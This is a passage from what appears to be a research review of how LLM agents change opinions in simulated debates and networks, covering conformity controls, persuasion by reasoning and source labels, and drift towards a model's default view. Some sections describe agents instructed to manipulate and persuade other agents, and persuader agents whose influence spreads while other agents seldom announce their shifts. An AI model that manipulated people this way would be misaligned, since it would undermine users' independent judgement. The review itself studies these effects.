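The attractors also differed between models. On legal abortion, the estimate was +1.93 for Mixtral but −0.27 for DolphinMixtral, a version retrained to remove the original's alignment. In a study of only one of these models, the agents' shared drift could easily have looked like the natural result of discussing abortion.

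The equation has no term for an agent's own earlier text, and the researchers didn't run any agents without a partner. If writing its own messages moves an agent towards the model's default view, as the sealed monologues suggest, that movement will probably appear as topic bias in the equation. The equation can therefore help separate a partner's influence from the model's own tendencies, but it can't be used to identify where those tendencies come from.

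### Peers' answers and peers' reasoning

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates the effect of seeing other agents' answers from the effect of seeing their explanations, though it uses exam questions with correct answers. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered each question separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again in three parallel runs, all starting from that copy's first answer. In the self-reflection run, it saw nothing from the other copies. In the stance-only run, it saw their answers, and in the full-reasoning run, it saw their answers and explanations.

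| Run | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 37.0% |
| Stance-only | 46.8% |
| Full reasoning | 50.6% |

By subtraction, the other agents' answers added about 10 percentage points to the share of answers that changed, and their reasoning added another 4. Someone who saw only the last run might conclude that debate changed half the answers.

The study also defines "strict conformity" as keeping an answer under self-reflection but switching to a peer's answer in the stance-only run. This happened in 960 of 3,277 eligible cases, or 29%. From the published counts, 1,094 answers changed only when peers' answers were visible, and 581 changed only when they were not. The 10 points are the net difference between these groups, while strict conformity counts only movement in one direction, so the two figures are compatible.

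Some changes counted as strict conformity may also be due to chance. An unstable agent may keep its answer in the single self-reflection run, then switch to a peer's answer at random. On another set of exam questions, GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of pairs of identical requests. Repeating the self-reflection run several times would show how often this happens.

The need for a control is clearest with Qwen3-Plus, which changed 74% of its answers under self-reflection and 48% when it could see its peers' answers. Without the self-reflection control, a researcher would have attributed the 48% to peer influence, even though the model changed more answers without seeing its peers'. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12% of its answers under self-reflection.

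The same three runs would work for debates about euthanasia, because sorting the changes by source doesn't require a known correct answer. But the percentages shouldn't be applied to those debates, because they come from exam questions on which copies of one model disagreed, and those are probably the questions on which the model was least certain.

### Why switch rates differ so much

Some of the variation between studies comes from what they count and how their debates start. The low rate that Qian found is per turn, and an agent can switch on any of several turns in a debate. Qian's agents also mostly agreed from the outset, while Jang and colleagues forced an even split on questions where the model strongly favoured one side. With that split, half of the agents will have switched if all three on the unpopular side change their position.

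Another possible reason is that an agent is less likely to change its answer when a starting answer is visible in the context. Several results fit this hypothesis.

| Comparison | First answer not visible | First answer or position visible |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, policy debates | 40–49% changed | 0–15% changed |
| *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, exam questions without peers | 22.4% of pairs differed | 8.8% changed |
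| Kumaran and colleagues, latitudes of cities | 32.5% changed | 13.1% changed |

The most direct test is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the model Gemma 3 12B two possible latitudes for a city and asked it to choose one. It then received advice, supposedly from another model, and chose again. The researchers either left its first answer in the context or replaced it with "xx", and kept everything else almost the same. The model changed its answer much less often when the first answer was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer.

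Nobody has yet cleanly shown that seeing their own earlier answers makes agents less likely to change them on contested questions. Exam questions and questions about latitude have correct answers, and the policy debates included a line that the agents may have treated as an order. Agents also sometimes change answers they can see. In MAD Bench, agents could see their own previous responses, yet almost every divided group became unanimous in the twelve-round debates, while most groups in the control stayed divided.

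That result seems to contradict the small peer effect in the policy debates, but the two studies used different matched controls. Batra and colleagues kept each agent's previous response in view, which may have preserved the original split when agents worked alone. The sealed monologues of Jang and colleagues started with no record of the agent's position, so agents could drift to the same side without any contact. Discussion therefore appears to have a larger effect when compared with the first control than with the second. The models, personas and questions also differed, so this explanation needs its own experiment. Researchers could run the same contested questions with and without peers, and with the first answer visible or hidden. They could introduce the visible answer with the neutral wording "Your earlier answer was" instead of "You support".

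## What persuades an agent

A matched control can show that an agent's answer depended on reading other agents' messages, but a message may contain a verdict, reasons for it and the sender's name. To find out which of these persuades an agent, researchers change one and keep the rest of the context the same.

### The verdict and the reasons

Batra and colleagues studied moments in MAD Bench debates when an agent was about to respond to at least one peer that disagreed with it. They prepared four versions of what the agent would read: the peers' full responses, only each peer's final-answer line, the responses without that line, and no peer messages at all. For each version they calculated the margin *m*, which is positive when the peer's answer is more probable than the agent's previous answer. They defined the effect of a message as the increase in *m* over the version with no peer messages.

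The table gives the average effects for Qwen3.5-9B on questions about values. The last column applies them to a hypothetical agent that is choosing between two options and would pick the peer's answer 30% of the time if it read nothing.

| What the agent reads | Rise in the margin | Odds of the peer's answer | Invented agent picks the peer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.60 | 1.8 times higher | 44% |
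| Reasoning only | 1.39 | 4.0 times higher | 63% |
| Full response | 1.97 | 7.2 times higher | 75% |

Reasoning accounts for 70% of the sum of the two separate effects (1.39 ÷ (0.60 + 1.39)). The share was 66% for Llama and 68% for Gemma, the other two models.

"Reasoning" here means everything except the last line. An agent can still infer the verdict from a response that argues at length for, say, streaming pupils by ability, so the 70% includes any influence the verdict has in this way. The figure also doesn't show that agents respond more to good arguments than to bad ones. A researcher could test this by replacing the reasoning with an equally long but weak case for the same answer.

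*Not All Flips Are Conformity* seems to find the opposite: on exam questions, GPT-4o responded more to its peers' answers than to their explanations. Qwen's reasoning share was almost as high on knowledge questions (66%) as on values, so the type of question probably doesn't explain the difference. But the studies used different models and measures, and neither result can be converted into the other, because a large change in the odds alters an agent's final answer only if the agent was close enough to switching.

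### Changes of answer that come before the explanation

When an agent changes its answer in these debates, it also writes an explanation. Batra and colleagues tested whether the new answer depended on writing that explanation. They collected responses in which an agent had changed its answer, cut off the reasoning at various points, and recorded the model's most probable answer at each cut. The earliest cut came after the agent had read that round's messages but before it had written anything.

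| Changed answers that the model already favoured before writing any reasoning | In debate | Without peers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Qwen's debate figure was even higher, at 75% to 78%, on moral trade-offs and questions about ethical frameworks. Agents without peers usually still favoured another answer at the earliest cut and arrived at the new one as they wrote.

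Two checks on Qwen replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. When the replacement was a neutral sentence repeated to the length of the reasoning, a gap of 47 points remained between debate and control, so the length of the text does not explain the result. When the replacement was reasoning about a different question, the gap shrank to less than 5 points (53% in debate and 48% in the control). Batra and colleagues take this to mean that text which merely looks like reasoning does not preserve the effect. Another possible explanation is that the irrelevant text distracts the model. Many of the questions have only two options, and a distracted model may choose between them almost at random, which would give about 50% in both conditions.

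In roughly two-thirds of the cases where Qwen changed its answer in debate, it had already begun to favour the new answer before it wrote its explanation. If Margaret had run on this model and written that a second doctor's signature changed her mind, a researcher could probably have detected the switch before she wrote that sentence. Her explanation might still be correct, because she had already read Daniel's argument about the signature, but it would not be a record of her working towards the decision.

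Peers' reasoning had more influence than their bare answers, so the result does not show that agents copy answers and ignore the arguments. An agent's own reasoning may also change its answer, since about a third of Qwen's changed answers, and about half of the other models', were not yet the most probable option at the earliest cut. Agents seldom reasoned their way back to an old answer, however. In 97% to 99% of the cases where an agent kept its answer, that answer was already the most probable one before the agent wrote anything. All three models are small, and larger ones that reason at length may depend more on what they write.

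### The number of arguments on each side

Triedman and Shmatikov varied which of the human-written arguments for the MILLSTONE issues a model read. A model with no persona and no earlier answer in its context read a neutral question with no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. The researchers shuffled the arguments and asked each question in six wordings, 15 times each. Five models answered on all 107 issues, and another four, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, answered only on the ten that had most divided the first five.

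The models generally moved towards the side with more arguments. When asked whether historic statues should come down, Claude 3.5 Haiku supported and opposed removal equally often if it had read no arguments. It supported removal 100% of the time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time after reading only arguments against it. A three-to-one majority of arguments for removal produced 93% support, but the same majority against produced only 59% opposition.

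A single contrary argument can greatly change a model's answers. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it gave a negative assessment every time. Adding one argument in favour cut negative assessments to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single argument shifted answers on at least one issue by more than 50 percentage points.

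Each of the five models that answered on every issue kept the same opinion on some of them, even after reading arguments for only one side. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against it.

Triedman and Shmatikov also score each model's open-mindedness from 0 to 100, but this score is harder to interpret. An arrangement of arguments counts only if it reverses the model's usual answer, and balanced arrangements carry the most weight. A model that always says yes at first, always says no when most of the arguments are against, and otherwise keeps saying yes would score only 33, even though it seems very responsive. The five models scored between 5.2 and 7.1 on the full set.

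The definition of the score also conflicts with the worked example. The definition compares the share of the most common answer before and after the arguments. A model that went from 100% yes to 100% no would show no change, because that share is 100% both times. The worked example instead compares the share of yes answers, which would show a complete reversal. The raw percentages are safer evidence than the scores.

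The MILLSTONE models look far more persuadable than the agents in Qian's debates, which mostly kept their original options. One likely reason is that the MILLSTONE models had no earlier answer in view. They also read a prepared set of arguments, while Qian's agents heard mainly from agents that already agreed with them. Briefing material could settle the outcome before any agent writes a message, so anyone who provides it should count the arguments on each side.

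### Persuasive arguments and good arguments

If agents respond to the number of arguments, bad arguments may also persuade them. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) simulated debates in which one agent argued a position and another accepted, rejected or ignored the argument before updating its own view on a seven-point scale. The agents often produced fallacious arguments, and these influenced the agents that read them. Two kinds were particularly influential. Fallacies of relevance bring in irrelevant points, and fallacies of credibility rely on someone's standing instead of evidence, such as claiming that a policy must be right because a famous surgeon supports it.

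It is difficult to tell whether the fallacy itself persuades agents, because forceful arguments may contain more fallacies and also win more often for other reasons. The clearest test would give agents two versions of the same argument, one with the fallacy and one without.

The groups in these simulations consistently moved towards agreement, but the agents were more likely to accept views that favoured the statement under discussion. With the statement "Euthanasia should be legal", Daniel would therefore have an advantage over Margaret unrelated to the quality of his case. This resembles the agreement bias that Brockers and colleagues measured, and the remedy is also to run the debate again with the statement reversed. The agents also did not follow the bounded-confidence rule, under which they would have listened only to views close to their own.

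Carro and colleagues compared persuasiveness with judged quality on their 145 subjective questions. Four models debated in pairs, with three turns per debater, and each argued both sides. Claude 3.5 Haiku then decided which position was right. The researchers had already recorded the models' default views, so they could give each model one chess-style rating for debates in which it defended its own view and another for debates in which it argued against that view. All four models won more often when they defended their own view.

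Nevertheless, a second judge, GPT-5-chat, generally found models' arguments against their own views clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and examples. It compared pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of the same question, without being told which side the model favoured.

Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. A simpler explanation for the difference in wins is that the first judge had views of its own. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, it chose the same position on a given question about 84% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If its default view often matched the debaters', a model defending its own view was usually also defending the judge's. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by using questions on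 which the debater and the judge start with opposite views.

Speaking order also influenced the judge. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six model pairings. Wins are therefore a poor measure of argument quality, and studies that use them should at least swap the speaking order and measure the judge's default view.

### Who the message comes from

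An agent also responds to how the prompt describes the person or agent making an argument. Batra and colleagues showed agents their own earlier response and one from a peer arguing for a different answer. A note described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Some runs had no note. The table shows how changing the note multiplied the odds that an agent gave the peer's answer rather than its own previous one.

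| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor to a strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Track record influenced all three models more than professional status did, and a professorship could not make up for a poor record. Status had only a weak effect on Qwen, even though the model's internal activity contained the information. A simple statistical test could use that activity to tell the two descriptions of status apart, with a score of 0.85 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

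A good record is a sensible reason to trust someone on an exam question. It is much less clear what a good record on moral trade-offs would be, since nobody can grade the earlier answers as right or wrong. A researcher who wants to give agents reputations in a debate about euthanasia should test the effect of reputation on contested questions separately.

Jang and colleagues changed only the source label in front of an argument. They used agents based on respondents from the Korean poll on two unfinished reactors, 498 for each model. After reading summaries of both sides, each agent received one statement against its recorded position. The same statement appeared in four versions: labeled as the agent's own last turn, as coming from an expert who had studied the issue, as coming from another participant in the group, or with no source.

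| Agents that switched to the statement's side | Another participant | Expert | No source | Own last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 18.1% | 33.5% | 74.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6-luna | 57.0% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8% | 21.5% | 37.3% | 82.7% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 18.7% | 14.7% | 36.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 11.2% | 16.3% | 42.4% | 84.9% |

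Every model switched least often when a statement was attributed to either another participant or the expert, and both labels produced fewer switches than no label. Jang and colleagues conclude that agents discount what their peers say. However, the unlabelled statement appeared in the part of the prompt reserved for the discussion so far, so a model could have read it as the agent's own earlier message or as background information. The apparent discount for peers may therefore arise partly because models give extra weight to unattributed text.

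The figures for the agent's own last turn reflect consistency rather than persuasion in the ordinary sense. The agent couldn't see its earlier survey answer, so a statement labelled as its own was the only record it had and the clearest sign of which side it was supposed to be on. Some of the lowest figures may be mostly noise, because these models often change their answers when simply asked again.

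The results of both studies fit an advantage for expertise that varies widely between models. In MAD Bench, a professor's title more than doubled the odds that Gemma gave the peer's answer and made little or no difference for Qwen and Llama. The expert label in the Korean test reduced switching, but against a different baseline. In MAD Bench, a message without a description still came from another agent, so the closest comparison in the Korean test is between an expert and another participant. In that comparison, the expert won over more agents in five of the six models, by 5 to 22 points. The labels also differ, since "an expert who has studied this issue" suggests knowledge of the particular question, which a professor's title may not.

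The studies agree more clearly about how an agent responds to its own text. Batra and colleagues found that relabelling a peer's message as the agent's own raised the odds that the agent would give the answer in that message. Relabelling had about 40 times as much effect as moving the same message to a different place in the prompt. A program that drops or confuses speakers' names could therefore change the result of a debate even if the arguments stay the same.

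### Agents under instruction to persuade

*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) tested whether telling an agent to persuade makes it more persuasive. Each of its 480 debates had 20 rounds between a Discussant and an Opponent, with GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite playing the roles in all four combinations. The Discussant had no assigned position. The Opponent argued that climate change is mainly caused by human activity, argued that it is mainly natural, or stayed neutral. In half the debates, the Opponent was also told to manipulate and persuade the Discussant.

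The scientific answer to this question is that human activity is the main cause. A model that moves toward that answer may be returning to what it learned in training, so the results may not carry over to contested questions.

Both agents privately rated the issue from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes) before the debate and after every round. On average, Discussants moved towards natural causes by 0.50 points without the instruction and 0.32 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This average is a poor test of persuasion because Opponents argued for opposite sides, so an instruction that made all of them more persuasive could still leave it unchanged.

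The gap between the two agents' ratings grew by 0.23 points without the instruction and shrank by 0.21 with it. The gap was smaller with the instruction in all four combinations of models, but the margins of error always included zero. The instruction may have a modest effect that the study was too small to establish.

Two agents' opinions can also converge because the persuader moves towards the other agent's view. Opponents that argued for natural causes moved from 2.59 to 3.89, towards human causes, while their Discussants moved from 5.33 to 4.81. The Opponents moved more than twice as far as the Discussants they were supposed to convince, so studies of persuasion need to measure opinion change in both agents.

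The choice of models had a much clearer effect than the instruction. When Luna played both roles, the gap shrank by 1.26 points. When the two models debated each other, the gap grew by 0.83 points with Luna as the Discussant and 0.70 with Gemini. The instruction set a goal without suggesting any tactics, so more specific guidance could still help.

Siahkamari and colleagues also compared the private ratings with what the agents did in the conversation. At each turn after the opening message, an agent chose to accept, reject or ignore the other's argument. The researchers used these choices to calculate a second score, starting from the agent's first rating. Accepting moved the score one point towards the other agent's, rejecting moved it one point away, and ignoring left it unchanged. This score matched the private rating only about a third of the time, and the two differed by about 1.4 points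 on average.

Some of that difference probably comes from the rule. Discussants accepted 90% of arguments and Opponents 87%, but an agent can accept a point without changing its conclusion. Margaret could agree that a waiting period would prevent some abuses and still oppose legalisation just as strongly. The rule would nevertheless move her a full point towards Daniel. Frequent concessions, like the agreement labels in Qian's debates, are weak evidence that an agent has changed position.

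### Persuaders in a network

In a larger group, an agent may hear the persuader directly, hear others repeat the message, or hear a rival persuader. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examines all three situations. The researchers copied the structure of five real Twitter networks, with 18 to 42 members each, and filled them with agents that could post, comment, repost and like. In each run, either one agent campaigned for a policy statement or two campaigned on opposite sides, and the rest were not told to persuade anyone. The experiment used 55 statements, four models from OpenAI and Google, and two repetitions, for a total of 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

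After each round, the program asked every ordinary agent a seven-option question and combined the probabilities of its answers into a score from 0 (against) to 1 (for). For example, an agent that gave the fifth and sixth options a probability of 50% each would score (4/6 + 5/6) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The program then updated the description in the agent's persona to match its score, so a shift in one round became part of the agent's instructions for the next.

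With a single persuader, average scores generally moved away from the model's default view and towards the persuader. Among ordinary GPT-4o agents, 53% moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader and finished on its side. With two opposing persuaders, the averages finished much closer to the model's default view, and agents that began near neutral often swung back and forth. The share of GPT-4o agents that finished opposed to the statement rose from 4.5% to 25.5%.

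This looks much like the difference between one-sided and balanced arguments in MILLSTONE. A lone persuader argues for one side, while two rivals provide a more balanced set of arguments, which lets the model's own preference have more influence. Every run included at least one persuader, so the runs do not show how far the agents would have drifted without one.

A lone persuader moved the smallest share of agents in the densest network, where agents had the most connections. Depending on the model, 22% to 52% of agents there moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser networks. With two persuaders, the dense network instead had more agents moving towards the one in favour of the statement. Only one network was this dense, so something else about it could explain the difference.

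The program also recorded which agents had seen which posts. In runs with two persuaders, direct contact with either one predicted a small move in its direction in the next round, for all four models. Over a whole run, with about 50 contacts per side, these moves added up to 0.16 to 0.26 points for the persuader in favour and 0.22 to 0.32 points for the one against. The association was weaker for posts that reached an agent through another ordinary agent, adding up to 0.015 to 0.053 points over a run for the side against. Agents with no instruction to persuade may therefore pass on a persuader's influence.

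The researchers stress that these are associations. They set each agent's starting view according to its position in the network, so agents close to a persuader differed from the others before they had read anything. With only one persuader, the number of contacts barely predicted movement, even though more agents moved toward the persuader's view. Perhaps most agents saw the persuader so often that their exposure differed little.

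Agents rarely announced these shifts. By the second and third rounds, 94% of ordinary agents' messages used a technique that a persuader had already used, such as pointing out how many others agree. But only 0.18% of messages declared a reversal, and 12.4% softened an earlier position. Someone reading only the posts would have missed much of the change in the scores. The scores may also have moved partly because the persuaders' posts were still in view when agents answered the question. Asking the agents again with an empty feed and the original persona would show whether they keep their new views without those posts.

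## Where groups end up: default views, consensus and polarisation

During a discussion, a group's opinions may gather around the model's default view, settle in the middle of the members' starting views, or move towards the extremes. Researchers have reported all three outcomes, sometimes from very similar experiments.

### Telling the three patterns apart

In this invented example, three agents rate a statement from 0 to 10, and the model's default view is 7.

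| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 4, 8 | 5 | 2.16 |
| After moving to the default view | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.82 |
| After moving to the middle of the group | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.82 |
| After moving to the extremes | 2, 3, 10 | 5 | 3.56 |

Researchers need both the mean and the spread of the agents' views to tell these outcomes apart. Even these two measures are not enough if the default view is already in the middle of the starting views, so researchers should choose starting views whose average is well away from the default.

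Like-minded groups make it easiest to tell why opinions change. Suppose three agents start at 7, 8 and 9 and the default view is 4. Their ratings should fall if they drift to the default, gather around 8 if they average, and rise if they reinforce one another. But if the default view were 10, a rise could come from either reinforcement or drift.

### Partisans who moved to the model's view

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, ran the experiment that many later studies build on or dispute. They used GPT-3.5 to write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents. A third kind of agent had no political persona and was told only "You are an American". The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, which had sharply divided the parties in a 2023 Pew survey. After each round, the researchers had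 every agent rate from 0 to 10 how serious the problem was, and kept these ratings out of the conversation. They ran each debate 40 times with different personas and averaged the results.

The persona-free agent's ratings stayed steady while the partisan agents' ratings moved towards them. On three topics the persona-free agent leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republicans moved the most. On illegal immigration it leaned to neither side, and both parties moved towards the middle. The largest changes came in the first round.

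The persona-free agent might have persuaded the others, so Taubenfeld and colleagues also ran the debates without it, and the partisans still drifted in the same direction. Pairs of Republicans became more moderate with or without the persona-free agent, and pairs of Democrats also moved towards the default view. Averaging can't explain the movement within these pairs, because two agents that both start at 2 would stay at 2. Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B gave similar results.

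These findings extend the earlier result that agents converge on scientific facts, though how serious a problem is depends on both facts and values. The study had no matched control, so it doesn't show whether the agents needed to hear each other to converge.

### Retraining the model

In those debates, the default view and the endpoint came from the same model, so their agreement was only a correlation. The wording of the personas or topics could have produced the drift, so Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the model and kept everything else the same.

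The researchers had a Republican agent running on Mistral 7B answer 100 broad political questions 20 times each. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on those 2,000 answers and repeated the debates with the original personas. All three agents now rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Fine-tuning on a Democratic agent's answers had the opposite effect.

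Stronger training also produced a larger change. In the debate on racism, the persona-free agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to 5.1 when training could alter relatively few parameters, and to 1.9 when it could alter many more. The strongest version also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.0% to 48.6%. But a different training method lowered the racism rating further, to 0.4, and the test score only to 57.0%, so damage to the model is unlikely to explain the shift.

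This supports a causal reading because the personas and topics were identical before and after fine-tuning. The model's parameters affect where the agents finish. But fine-tuning affected every agent and could have changed the partisans' starting views as well as the default view. To show that the default view attracts agents during a conversation, a researcher would also need to measure how far each agent moves from its new starting point.

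### What newer models do

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) compared six models on whether governments should subsidise electric cars. Each group had ten agents running the same model, with starting views spread evenly from −0.8 (against) to +0.8 (for). In each of 20 rounds, every agent read all the others' statements and then answered six survey items. Three items favoured subsidies and three opposed them, so an agent that agreed equally with everything would score zero. In a control, the agents answered the survey 20 times and could see their own earlier answers, but didn't write or read statements.

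The standard deviation of views began at 0.47 in every group. The table shows where it ended. (Four of the control figures come from the differences that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report.)

| Model | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
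| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In five of the six models, agents' views drew closer together even without discussion. Discussion brought them closer still in three of those five, made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5, and left Claude Sonnet 5's agents further apart than they would have been without it.

To identify the pattern, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues fitted several equations to the agents' views and compared them using a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. The best fit for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 was Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, which mixes the group's opinions with each agent's starting view. The best fit for Gemini was usually an equation that draws views towards a single point, in this case −0.29, slightly against subsidies. An equation that pushes agents towards the extremes fitted Claude Sonnet 5, and the result for Claude Sonnet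 4.5 was unclear.

These labels are easy to overinterpret. The averaging rule fitted Claude Opus 5 best, yet its agents' views narrowed just as much when there were no other agents to average with. Because the starting views were symmetrical around zero, a pull towards the group's average looks the same as a drift towards a neutral default view. Repeating the experiment with eight supporters and two opponents would help separate these explanations. The polarising equation fitted Claude Sonnet 5 even though its agents ended closer together than they began. On a second issue, the four-day working week, the averaging rule fitted that model better.

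A second set of agents had stronger personas, such as a climate scientist who considers rapid subsidies "a moral necessity". Without discussion, every agent in the five models tested stayed on its assigned side for all 20 rounds. With discussion, the share that did so remained 100% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini but fell to 97% for Claude Sonnet 5, 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60% for Claude Opus 5. Another 20% of the Claude Opus 5 agents crossed the midpoint, and the remaining 20% presumably stopped exactly on it.

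Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues attribute these losses to interaction. But the control agents also wrote no statements, and many agents in Jang and colleagues' sealed monologues changed sides after writing alone. The losses could therefore come from an agent's own messages, other agents' messages or both. The choice of model clearly matters, since under the same protocol some groups ended up divided and others came close to agreement.

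### Hardening in like-minded groups

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) found that Republican agents in mixed groups generally moved towards the neutral agent, as in the 2024 study. Their result for like-minded groups was different. Two agents from the same party rarely hardened their views when they debated alone, but after a neutral agent joined, two Republicans hardened on illegal immigration, and two Democrats hardened on gun violence and abortion.

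The neutral agent's presence can't be the whole explanation, because like-minded pairs in the 2024 study became more moderate even when a persona-free agent was present. The two experiments also differed in several other ways.

| | Taubenfeld and colleagues | Bandaru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model for like-minded groups | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.2 |
| Question about guns | How serious a problem is gun violence? | Should gun ownership laws be stricter? |
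| Source of the score | The agent's private rating, 0 to 10 | Another model's reading of its message, 1 to 7 |
| Debates per condition | 40 | 10 |
| Goal of the partisans | Reply in the debate | Influence the neutral agent |

The instruction to influence others and the scoring method may together explain much of the conflict. Partisans may argue more forcefully when there is a neutral agent to win over. A model that scores their messages could record this as a more extreme opinion even if their private ratings would have stayed the same. Running the debates with and without the instruction, and collecting both kinds of score each time, would test this.

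The default view could also explain some of the hardening. In the mixed debates on gun control, the neutral agent agreed with the Democrats, so two Democrats who became more supportive of strict laws may have been drifting towards the model's default position. The Republican result on immigration is harder to explain this way, because the neutral agent leaned towards the Democrats on that topic.

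The hardening may also be due to chance. It appeared in three of the eight combinations of party and topic, with ten debates for each. Bandaru and colleagues identified it from trend lines that moved away from the neutral score of 4, which some lines will do at random. They also noticed that, without a neutral agent, one of the two Republicans often abandoned its persona and argued against the other. This would make the pair's average look moderate even though neither agent had been persuaded. A neutral participant doesn't always push views outwards. In the simulated groups of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a language model instructed to be neutral drew extreme opinions towards the middle.

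### Extreme opinions and echo chambers

Studies of larger networks often report polarisation, but they may measure either the positions agents hold or how agents sort themselves. Suppose two agents are at 2 on an opinion scale and two are at 8, and each is linked to all the others. If the program removes every link between the two sides, each agent is left with one neighbour that shares its opinion, so echo chambers form even though no agent has changed its opinion.

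Some experiments do report more extreme opinions. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), agents discussing a topic in echo chambers could move to extreme stances. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeated an earlier network simulation in which agents mainly read neighbours with similar beliefs. Averaged over five runs, both polarisation and agreement between neighbours increased. The debates with like-minded pairs lacked this kind of filter, which could choose new neighbours as opinions changed.

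Jiang and colleagues separated sorting from opinion change more clearly. They compared 50 language model agents with 50 agents that followed a numerical averaging rule, using starting opinions from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. After every round, the program linked each agent to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own original opinion. Echo chambers formed in both populations from all three types of starting network, so the linking rule was the main cause. But the final variance of opinions was 0.30 among the language model agents and 0.60 among the rule-based agents. The language model agents had also moved much further from their original positions. *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation* (2025) instead has the language model choose which links to change, so the model contributes to the sorting.

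When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let GPT-4.1 agents choose whom to read, the agents mostly picked peers with similar views. The spread of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.44, compared with a fall to 0.34 when everyone read everyone. Groups that began neutral stayed almost unanimous, with a spread of about 0.03, so selective reading preserved existing disagreement but did not create it.

Adding group labels and having agents give more weight to members of their own group raised GPT-4.1's spread to 0.58, which the researchers describe as outright polarisation. But the spread among GPT-4.1's agents was already 0.60 without any discussion. The labels and weighting may therefore have mainly stopped discussion from bringing the agents' views closer together.

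### Network structure and the drift towards agreement

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026) points out that the 2025 debates by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues left out network structure. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) added it in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, where 100 agents debated whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. One camp started at "strongly disagree" and the other at "strongly agree". The researchers varied homophily, the tendency to link to similar agents, from 0 (links only between camps) to 1 (links only within them).

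In each of 100 rounds, every agent received a neighbour's argument and accepted, rejected or ignored it. Its opinion on a seven-point scale then changed according to the one-point rule that Siahkamari and colleagues used for their second score.

When the two camps were equal in size, agents using the small model Llama 3.2 3B drifted towards agreement at every level of homophily up to 0.75, but more slowly as homophily rose. When agents were linked only to the opposing camp, "agree" became the most common opinion even when 90 of the 100 agents had started at "strongly disagree". With the same 90–10 split at homophily levels from 0.25 to 0.75, opinions stayed mostly on the disagreeing side.

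The network helped the ten supporters win over the 90 opponents, so their victory is weaker evidence that agents prefer to agree than it looks. When links run only between camps, all 90 opponents hear supporters in the first round, while only the ten supporters hear opponents. The equal camps provide better evidence of a drift towards agreement, because at the start the same number of agents hear each side.

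Even there, the agents may have been drifting towards a default view that the ship is the same. Every run used wording that said the ship was the same, so a habit of agreeing would produce the same result. Cau and colleagues mention earlier work with the opposite wording, in which the effect depended heavily on the model.

Agents using Gemma 3 4B barely changed their opinions in any of these networks. When the prompt also included the distribution of their neighbours' opinions, many moved towards agreement in networks with low homophily. This information therefore affected them more than one neighbour's argument did.

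The updating rule produces some of the results by itself. Two agents with identical opinions never change them, so two uniform camps with no links between them would stay apart whatever the model wrote. The prompt also lets agents choose to "IGNORE" their "original opinion", which sounds like giving it up, but the program leaves the opinion unchanged. The study used only one network for each level of homophily, so the layout of that network may have affected the outcome.

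### A threshold for shared bias

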